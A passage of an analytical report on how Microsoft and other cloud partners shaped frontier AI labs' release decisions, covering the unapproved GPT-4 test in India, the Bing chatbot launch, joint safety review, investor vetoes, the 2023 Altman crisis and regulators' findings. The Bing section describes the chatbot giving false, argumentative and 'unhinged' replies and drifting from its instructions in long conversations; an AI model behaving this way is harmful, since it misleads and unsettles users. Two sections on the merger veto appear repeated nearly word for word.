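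Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says that Altman failed to tell the directors. The public accounts do not establish when he learned of the test. If he knew by the meeting, he kept a serious breach from the directors responsible for overseeing him; otherwise, the joint process was so weak that OpenAI's chief executive could miss the public's first use of GPT-4.

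McCauley testified that the directors could not rely on the information they received to make decisions "in an informed way". TechCrunch counts the India test among the warning signs that led them to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

OpenAI has replied only in general terms. In 2024 its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record. At the trial, its lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's company, xAI. OpenAI did not dispute on either occasion that the test took place. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original structure, so the verdict does not settle what happened in India.

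#### Little danger, but a bad precedent

Campbell said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could rely on, though she did not think this model was very dangerous. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid to testify as an expert, similarly said that if something needs a safety review, the review has to happen.

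She was probably right about the danger, because OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public less than four months after the complaint from India and no catastrophe followed. But Microsoft could not have been sure in November 2022, because one purpose of the review it skipped was to find out what the model could do.

Microsoft itself decided that the stakes of the test were low, and it had more to gain from the test than anyone. A joint board exists so that the company with a product to launch does not make that judgement alone. This weakens the argument that rules should bend when the stakes are low, and that Microsoft, by starting with a small test in one country, was doing roughly what a careful company would do, only without permission.

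### Bing's public launch

Microsoft introduced the new Bing at its headquarters on February 7, 2023, and Altman was there to discuss it. The chatbot opened as a limited preview, which Microsoft planned to expand to millions of people within weeks, according to Fortune (2023). Two weeks later, Microsoft said that more than a million people in 169 countries had access.

Many observers assumed that Bing's chatbot ran on GPT-4, but Microsoft did not confirm it until OpenAI unveiled the model on March 14. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the preview in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version" of GPT-4, as quoted in GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing’s AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI’s new GPT-4*.

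#### What went wrong

Within days, users were collecting examples of false, argumentative and "unhinged" answers (Fortune, 2023). The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours, during which it told him its real name was Sydney, and he came away "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened" (Mollman, 2023). Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but the woman in India had reported something very similar eleven weeks before the launch.

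Microsoft responded by capping the number of exchanges people could have with the chatbot per day and per conversation, according to Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early*. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* gives the per-conversation limit as five turns.

The cap was a crude fix for a technical problem. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a hostile or confused reply becomes part of the input for the next one. Over a long conversation, the chatbot can drift far from its original instructions. A five-turn limit leaves little room for such drift, and would have ended Roose's two-hour conversation within minutes. Microsoft later listed the limit among its safety measures for Bing, along with content filters and a gradual release.

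#### OpenAI's warnings

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot too early on an unreleased version of GPT-4. OpenAI urged Microsoft to move slowly, according to Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*. Lokmat Times (2023), relaying the Journal's account, reported that OpenAI had warned it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange responses, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway.

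OpenAI's staff had correctly predicted the problem, but they gave a warning, which is much weaker than a refusal. Altman appeared at the launch, and he wrote on Twitter that month that it was critical to show people such tools "early, while still somewhat broken". Mehdi took the same view, telling Axios that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises that remark. Some people at OpenAI were probably more worried about Bing than Altman was. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a delay, since Bing was about to compete with ChatGPT using a better model. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered or how senior the people who gave the warnings were.

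Microsoft was in a hurry partly because of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of the public release, while Microsoft was already building OpenAI's models into Bing. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) reports that some Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing, while others thought Bing could learn from how people used ChatGPT. Google also gave Microsoft a reason to move fast, since it announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event.

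#### Why a joint review might not have helped

If Shaw was right that a joint body approved the early-2023 release, Bing's failures are in one respect more troubling than the India test, because the joint review took place and the product still failed. One explanation is that the joint body reviewed the model, but Microsoft alone reviewed the finished chatbot, where many of the faults appeared in long conversations.

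The two companies may also have been working on different versions. OpenAI spent about six months after GPT-4's initial training making it safer and more reliable, partly by training it further on people's ratings of its answers. Microsoft had received the model in the summer, near the start of that work. Bing's chatbot behaved so unlike ChatGPT that some outsiders suspected Microsoft had adapted an early version itself. Microsoft's description of the model as an "early version" is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. If the suspicion is correct, most people first used GPT-4 through a product that lacked much of OpenAI's safety work.

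The Bing launch also weakened the safety case for delaying GPT-4, whether or not anyone at Microsoft wanted OpenAI to hurry. If OpenAI's testers had found a serious problem in late February and OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until May, more than a million people would still have had a version of the model through Bing, unless Microsoft agreed to withdraw it. None of the accounts suggests that the launch changed the date of OpenAI's own release.

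### Problems that began inside OpenAI

The joint board's troubles came from within OpenAI as well as from Microsoft. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to the summary of Hagey's book. Altman may have misunderstood the joint board's decision or misled the directors. Nothing in the account suggests that Microsoft had asked for the other two enhancements or had any part in what he told them.

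Mira Murati, who had become OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a dispute over a later model in recorded testimony that the court heard in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, she made sure the model went through the board anyway.

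Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that Altman had released it without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. In Murati's version, the review took place. Hers is better evidence, because she was testifying under oath about her own actions, while Molo was asking Schizer to assume facts that he hoped to prove.

Murati had reasons to be critical of Altman, whom she accused of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. But if her account is accurate, the board OpenAI shared with Microsoft helped to contain a danger to the process that came from the lab itself. It gave Murati an established requirement to insist on when Altman told her it did not apply.

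### What a joint board can do when one member can ship alone

A joint board is supposed to make a release depend on two companies' judgement. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and there is a 10% chance that the lab mistakenly thinks it safe and a 20% chance that its partner does. If their mistakes are independent and both must agree, the chance of a release is

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

If either company can release the model alone, the chance is

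1 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 28%

This is higher than it would be if only one of them had the model. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. In practice, the companies would see many of the same test results and make some of the same mistakes, so the gap would be smaller, but it would still be a reason to require both to agree.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a procedure that required a joint review, but during the India test Microsoft could act alone because it had the model, the servers and a product to put it in. According to Kokotajlo, when the safety board found out, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from extending the rollout.

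OpenAI was badly placed to punish the breach because in November 2022 it still relied on Microsoft's servers and was negotiating its next investment. No published document shows that this dependence kept OpenAI quiet. But even without a threat from Microsoft, a lab in that position would have reason to hesitate before accusing its only large investor of breaking a safety agreement.

A lab could protect itself better by running the model on servers that only its own staff can operate, giving the partner access through an API, and switching off that access if the partner launched without approval. The Journal reported that only a few Microsoft teams could see OpenAI's code and model weights, according to Lokmat Times. That restriction probably helped protect OpenAI's secrets, but it did not stop Microsoft from putting the model into Bing. The companies could also have written a penalty into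 their contract, such as a pause in the delivery of new models. Either measure would make the licence worth less to the partner, which would presumably want to pay less for it.

Without such powers, a joint board can still find faults if both companies are willing to wait for its review. It can also keep a record of what it approved, which lets a director like Toner check what a chief executive tells her. It is much less useful against a company that has already decided to launch.

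#### Whether the board still operates

Nobody outside the two companies can say with confidence whether the Deployment Safety Board still meets. Microsoft said in 2023 that it expected the process to "evolve over time". The latest review that the trial witnesses reportedly described is the one Murati insisted on. If Molo identified the model correctly, that review was in late 2023, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo.

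OpenAI has since set up its own procedures for reviewing releases. *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (Tong) describes a plan, published in December 2023, under which an advisory group reviews safety reports, executives decide what to release, and directors can reverse those decisions. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the work of this Safety Advisory Group and of the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors announced in May 2024 that oversees major model releases. These bodies can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but as far as the public descriptions show, they cannot stop Microsoft from launching a product that uses a model Microsoft already has.

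The announced terms of the October 2025 agreement do not give the joint board a role in setting Microsoft's safety guardrails. The board may still be active, but it was designed for a time when Microsoft was the only cloud company with OpenAI's models. Amazon can now adapt those models for its own applications, and Amazon and OpenAI have not publicly described a joint board to review what Amazon launches.

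## Vetoes, consultation rights and the threat to hire a lab's staff

OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI worried that if two labs raced at the end, neither would have time to be careful.

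Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, made this "merge and assist" promise his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. The New Yorker reported this from his notes in an April 2026 investigation, which the newsletter Tech Brew summarised. Amodei is not a neutral source, since he now runs OpenAI's main competitor, but OpenAI's June 2019 memo supports his account by listing any merger among the Major Decisions.

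Microsoft's veto covered only part of OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and help it. OpenAI could have stopped competing, for example by shelving its next model, and none of the known approval rights would have prevented that. Helping the other project would have been harder. A merger needed Microsoft's approval, and from 2020 handing over GPT-3 would probably have breached Microsoft's exclusive licence to it.

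If OpenAI can't keep the second half of the promise, it is also less likely to keep the first. In a merger, OpenAI's staff and investors might receive shares in the winning project. If OpenAI can only stop, they give up their product and get nothing for it.

Microsoft had a formal part in reviewing OpenAI's models through the Deployment Safety Board. Its investment also gave it a say in OpenAI's ownership and structure and, in one crisis, some influence over who ran the company. Because a lab's leaders choose its release dates, a partner that can affect who leads the lab, or limit what those leaders can do with the company, may influence releases without discussing a model.

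### Microsoft's approval rights

OpenAI's for-profit arm began in 2019 as a partnership whose investors did not manage the business. However, certain "Major Decisions" needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed $1 billion, 85% of the total, so it could block any of these decisions even if every other investor supported it.

An approval right lets its holder block a decision but not impose one, so Microsoft could not use it to appoint a chief executive or order a launch. But a company that needs consent on one matter may make a concession on another to get it.

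OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent in 2025, when it wanted to replace its capped-profit structure with a more conventional company. GeekWire reported that Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that the company's approval rights covered the change. A financing led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. Microsoft had no board seat and, in Wetter's words, "zero voting rights", but it could have stopped OpenAI from getting the money.

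At the start of the negotiations, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation presumably suited Microsoft because its capped claim on profits would make up a larger share of a less valuable company. The two companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which fell to 27% after SoftBank's investment. Microsoft also obtained its longer licence to OpenAI's models in the same negotiations.

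OpenAI had told the CMA in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use the proposed restructuring to increase its influence, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the full text of the regulator's merger decision. The public version omits what OpenAI thought Microsoft wanted influence over. Nobody outside the talks can say which concessions were traded for which, but Microsoft's right over OpenAI's corporate form probably helped it obtain rights over OpenAI's models, and those rights affect releases much more directly.

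Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, Microsoft could also appoint a director to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. It never used this right, and the 2023 agreement dropped it. Microsoft might have learned less about launches from the seat than one would expect, since OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. Microsoft had a few weeks' notice even without a director.

### A veto over standing down

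In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, and suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It worried that if two labs were racing at the end, neither would have time to be careful.

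Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, made this "merge and assist" promise his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. The New Yorker reported this from his notes in its April 2026 investigation, which the newsletter Tech Brew summarised. Amodei is not a neutral source, since he now runs OpenAI's main competitor. But OpenAI's June 2019 memo supports his account by listing any merger among the Major Decisions.

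Microsoft's veto covered only part of OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and help it. OpenAI could have stopped competing on its own, for example by shelving its next model, and none of the known approval rights would have prevented that. Helping the other project would have been harder, because a merger needed Microsoft's approval and, from 2020, handing over GPT-3 would probably have breached Microsoft's exclusive licence to it.

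Without the merger, OpenAI would also have been less likely to stop. In a merger, its staff and investors might receive shares in the leading project. If OpenAI could only stop, they would give up their product and get nothing for it. But Microsoft would have had little reason to agree to a merger, particularly if the leading project belonged to Google, whose progress had prompted Microsoft to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft might have consented for a high enough price, or if it too had become frightened of the race.

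OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. The closest case was in November 2023, when its directors approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported at the time that the approach was part of an attempt to persuade him to replace Altman, and that it did not get far. No published account attributes the failure to Microsoft's veto. But if the 2023 agreement kept the veto, the directors would have needed the consent of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, to complete a merger, even though they could dismiss their chief executive on their own authority.

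### The offer to hire everyone

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, without consulting Microsoft. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired. By the following Tuesday night, OpenAI had announced his return, and three of the four directors who removed him were leaving the board.

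On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith wrote that Microsoft had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and could file it when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk". Late on Sunday Nadella announced publicly that Microsoft would hire Altman and some of his colleagues. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and on Tuesday morning Microsoft confirmed that it would take any of them.

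Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at the 2026 trial he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. The lower figure may be an estimate and the higher one a ceiling. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time, so $25 billion was about $32 million per employee. It was also nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

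Microsoft's offer meant that employees risked very little by signing the petition. Someone who resigns in protest normally loses a salary, a large holding of shares and the project they were working on, and has to hope that colleagues will follow. Microsoft promised to replace the pay and the shares, and it had the servers and a licence to the models, so the work could have continued. The directors still had full legal authority over OpenAI, but they risked losing almost all of its staff.

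Nadella denied at trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. In his deposition he called the hiring plan "definitely not my preferred thing" and said the worst outcome would have been for the staff to go to competitors. The CMA, which read internal documents from both companies, found that Microsoft had minimal direct contact with the directors and that it influenced these events but did not drive them. OpenAI's executives and staff organised the petition. But the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. This is about as clear a case of leverage as the public record contains, because Microsoft changed what the directors stood to lose and hardly needed to speak to them to do so.

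All three hyperscalers have since hired the heads of smaller AI companies. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists deals from 2024 in which Microsoft hired the chief executive of Inflection, Amazon hired Adept's, and Google hired Character.AI's. Hiring away a frontier lab's staff would now cost far more than in 2023. If Anthropic's staff were waiting for shares worth 3% of the company, matching them at its listing price would cost about $45 billion.

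#### Vetting the new directors

Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board while he was negotiating his return. In text messages on November 21, he asked whether one person would be "ok with you". Nadella answered no, and Scott's response to a proposed member was "strong strong no". The first public version of the messages left out the names, but two came out when Nadella testified at trial in May 2026, GeekWire reported.

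| Person discussed | Microsoft's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected | Not chosen |
| Bing Gordon, investor and former Amazon director | Nadella objected | Not chosen |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith called the choice "too risky" | Appointed that month |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Appointed later |

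GeekWire described the exchange as something close to a "shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had sought his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it. Summers's appointment supports Nadella's account. Smith objected, Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with it", and Summers joined the board. The CMA likewise concluded that Microsoft did not have a decisive role in choosing directors, though the published decision omits some of the CMA's reasoning.

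Nadella said he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Most large investors would mind if someone close to a rival could read their partner's plans. But this board ran a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, and Altman, who was asking for Microsoft's approval, was the executive the board would supervise. He told the Microsoft executives that he was looking forward to "a long-term configuration you can really depend on".

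### Whether the crisis was about a release

None of the messages GeekWire quoted from those days concerns a model or a launch date. The CMA found that the directors' decision to dismiss Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft. OpenAI later said an outside review had found that the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security" or on the pace of development (quoted in Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*).

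The public has only OpenAI's word for this because, as Tech Brew notes, the review did not end in a written report. OpenAI was responding to Helen Toner, who had just said on a podcast that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". The two statements can both be true, since directors can stop trusting what a chief executive tells them, including about safety, without judging any product unsafe. On either account, neither the directors nor Microsoft was trying to influence a particular launch.

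The change of directors could still have affected later releases. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both testified that the board was poorly informed, left, and their successors may have been less inclined to question a launch. But the board grew from four members in December 2023 to ten by January 2025, most of them independent, and the CMA thought this might mean more oversight. No public evidence connects the change of directors to any model's release date.

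The crisis may have had a more lasting effect on what OpenAI's directors think they can do. A board that wants to hold back a model against its chief executive's wishes can, as a last resort, dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed theirs in 2023, for other reasons, and had to reinstate him within five days.

### What the FTC's staff found in the contracts

In January 2024, two months after Altman's return, the FTC began studying the Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic partnerships. It sent orders to all five companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of anything, and collected material through September. Among other things, it asked how far each partner influenced decisions about the "initiation, launch, road-mapping, development, and discontinuation" of products.

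The FTC asked directly about release decisions, but its staff published little of the answer. The staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab. One gave the partner input on a subject redacted in the public version, and at least one gave it advance notice of important decisions. The partners had used these rights to varying degrees. The staff did not describe any launch that a partner had rescheduled.

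They did find a contract term that could delay a release. At least one lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as those it sold directly, so in effect it could not release a new model itself before launching it there. If the partner's engineers were late, the lab had to wait. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a similar Azure-first rule in 2026, but private contracts apparently contained such rules at least a year and a half before that.

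A parity term can delay a launch but cannot force one, since the lab can comply by not releasing the model at all. One cloud company said its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the lab released them, which suggests that it cared more about not falling behind than about when the releases happened. The term may also have been less strict in practice than it sounds. In March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 a week before Azure's customers could get it, and in 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus about six weeks before it reached Amazon's Bedrock. Either the term did not cover these releases or the partner did not insist on it.

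The FTC removed the names because it had to protect the companies' trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell which lab had agreed to the parity term or whether the term remained in force through the many renegotiations since.

The two Republican commissioners voted to publish the study but dissented from its fifth section, on how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson told readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism" (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Holyoak shared his concerns but thought the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI products (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025). She also wanted to know whether contracts between such companies might impose design requirements that restrict speech. Neither commissioner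 dissented from the fourth section, which contains the consultation and parity rights.

### The UK's merger decisions

UK merger law distinguishes the ability to influence a company's policy, which the CMA calls material influence, from the ability to determine it, which it calls de facto control. The CMA invited comments on Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 because it suspected that Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control through its part in Altman's return.

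Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It risked little by doing so, because the CMA was too late to review a change that old. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even that much influence. By September 2024 it was telling the CMA that Microsoft had potential levers through five "critical inputs", which the public version does not name. OpenAI was then preparing to negotiate its restructuring and had reason to stress its dependence, but the CMA also had the companies' internal documents and concluded from them that Microsoft's influence was considerable.

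Some of the CMA's findings concern who could use OpenAI's models, which is part of a release decision. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API. Microsoft's control over computing also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and work with businesses that used other clouds. In late 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue something, but the CMA redacted all details of what it was.

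OpenAI also made decisions that went against Microsoft's interests. It chose for itself which models to develop. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said directly targeted Microsoft's customers, and in 2024 it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive. Microsoft cited these examples in its defence, but they are public record. They are consistent with the CMA's conclusion that Microsoft could put strong pressure on OpenAI but could not decide its policy. None of the published examples shows Microsoft changing the date of a model's release.

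The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) lists the formal inquiry as opening on March 4, 2025, after almost fifteen months of preliminary work, with the decision announced the next day. Critics suspected political pressure to favour economic growth. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called the outcome a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. In explaining its decision, the CMA gave particular weight to the looser computing terms of January 2025, which had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft. It stressed that it had found only that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger, not that the partnership was free of competition concerns.

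The CMA had already closed its inquiries into Anthropic's partners. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's deal was too small in the UK to qualify for review, so it did not assess how much influence Amazon had. In November it found that Google had not acquired even material influence over Anthropic. The Google decision is more informative, but both came before the much larger investments and computing contracts of 2026.

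### Anthropic's non-voting partners

Anthropic's founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, gave their own investors much less formal power. Its strategic partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. That exception is narrow in practice. Delaware law, for example, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on changes that would damage the rights of their own shares. If a partner sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary voting shares.

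A partner could not gain control by buying ordinary shares on the stock market either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. Anthropic said in its October prospectus that, just before the listing, it would issue a special share to a company owned by its seven founders. That share would carry 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so an investor with 15% of the ordinary voting shares would have about 7.5% of those votes.

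A partner without voting power or a board seat can still gain some influence by contract, through consent rights, advance notice or parity terms. Amazon or Google could also offer jobs to Anthropic's staff in a crisis, even though their shares are non-voting. But neither company has a known right to keep Claude, so employees who moved would probably have to leave their models behind.

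## What is known about partners asking for faster launches

In January 2023 Satya Nadella told Sam Altman that "sooner is best" for starting paid ChatGPT subscriptions. This is the closest any published message comes to a hyperscaler asking a frontier lab to hurry a launch, but it concerned charging for a product that millions of people already used. Stronger claims come from anonymous staff, plaintiffs who have not yet had to prove them, or inferences about what a partner would probably want.

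### The subscription messages

Nadella texted Altman in mid-January to ask when OpenAI planned to start charging. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month but said the date could slip. He wrote that the only real reason to rush was that "we are just so out of capacity and delivering a bad user experience". When he asked whether Nadella had a preference, Nadella said he would think about it and "weigh in", then added, "Overall getting this in place sooner is best". Gizmodo's *Document Disclosures Reveal Microsoft’s Influence as OpenAI Became a Revenue-Crazed Behemoth* quotes Altman's whole reply.

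Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers OpenAI had. Altman replied that legal issues had delayed charging but that it should start that week. ChatGPT Plus went on sale on February 1 for $20 a month.

GeekWire introduced these messages by writing that Microsoft "pushed OpenAI to monetize the product's success", which overstates them a little. Altman already had a launch date in mind when he asked for Nadella's opinion. The launch came slightly later than Altman had planned because of a legal problem, which Nadella's preference evidently did not override. Charging was a sensible response to the shortage, since OpenAI could give paying customers priority at busy times.

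The money at stake in a short delay was tiny for Microsoft, which was about to invest $10 billion. If 5% of ChatGPT's 6 million daily users had subscribed at once, they would have paid $6 million a month, so starting two weeks sooner would have brought in about $3 million. Nadella more likely wanted to find out whether people would pay at all. Microsoft could also wait for its return. GeekWire reported from the trial that the memo behind Microsoft's $92 billion target, which Brad Smith sent to the board that month, had a footnote about a 20% annual increase from 2025. That increase could roughly double the figure within four years.

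Still, Altman invited his largest investor to choose a date shortly before it put in $10 billion. If Nadella had asked him to wait until March, Altman might well have waited. The exchange is evidence that Altman would have taken a request seriously, but weaker evidence that Nadella made one.

Altman was already eager to please Microsoft in February 2021, when he wrote an email seeking up to $2 billion. He said OpenAI wanted to do everything it could "to make you all commercially successful". He wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can", and hoped it would be enthusiastic about investing again soon. The companies closed the deal in March. Altman named no product, and a chief executive seeking that much money will naturally promise quick returns. The published passages don't show anyone at Microsoft asking for speed.

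### Testimony and anonymous reports

Mira Murati's notes and deposition about the $100 million revenue target are the main sworn evidence that Microsoft set a condition OpenAI had to hurry to meet, but that condition concerned sales, not any model. Nadella's testimony in May 2026 did not concern launch dates. *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal account, reports him saying that Microsoft's agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, not control of the company. When he had to explain an earlier remark that Microsoft was not "hands off", he said he had meant the technology, which Microsoft would still have if OpenAI collapsed, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft was a defendant, so he had reason to play down its role.

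The anonymous reports mostly concern what OpenAI handed to Microsoft. In the best known, Mustafa Suleyman complained in 2024 that OpenAI was too slow. OpenAI could have satisfied him without releasing anything to the public. Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*, which quotes the New York Times, adds that Altman and others at OpenAI were angry that Suleyman was at Microsoft at all.

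Microsoft's contract with OpenAI may have given it a reason to want faster launches. Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* suggested that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work depended on how far a product had progressed, and that OpenAI could hold back its most advanced research if relations cooled. Under such terms, Microsoft would gain access sooner if OpenAI turned research into products sooner. This motive is inferred, and the October 2025 agreement later gave Microsoft rights to research anyway. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* reported that by 2025 OpenAI was sharing new releases with Microsoft only at the last minute, which would have left Microsoft little chance to hurry them.

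### The launches that staff called rushed

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024, was the first big model to go through the company's new protocol for testing whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by teaching them to build a biological weapon. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests because OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process," and the company invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun.

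OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He said this was long enough, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team would not want to do it again.

He had expected the problem, so his team ran rehearsals and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. In April he also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested.

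Under that plan, a bad result would have changed which model OpenAI launched, but not necessarily the May launch date. The plan was a reasonable precaution, and the testers expected GPT-4o to pass, but it suggests that the date mattered a great deal to someone. OpenAI was more flexible about individual features, and postponed GPT-4o's voice function to the autumn for more safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

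The Post's sources blamed OpenAI's leaders for the date, and the article does not mention Microsoft. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said the company had repeatedly done "rushed and not very solid" safety work to get products out on schedule. In the passage the Post quoted, he did not blame a partner for the schedule.

According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and describes OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. It quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless".

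OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", in the Financial Times text that Goldbach (2025) reproduced. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development, instead of the version the company releases. OpenAI maintained that the two were nearly identical, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*. Automation can shorten a test, but it helps less when experts need time to think of new ways a model could do harm. The reported reason for the haste was again competition, not a request from a cloud partner.

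### Lawsuits that accuse investors

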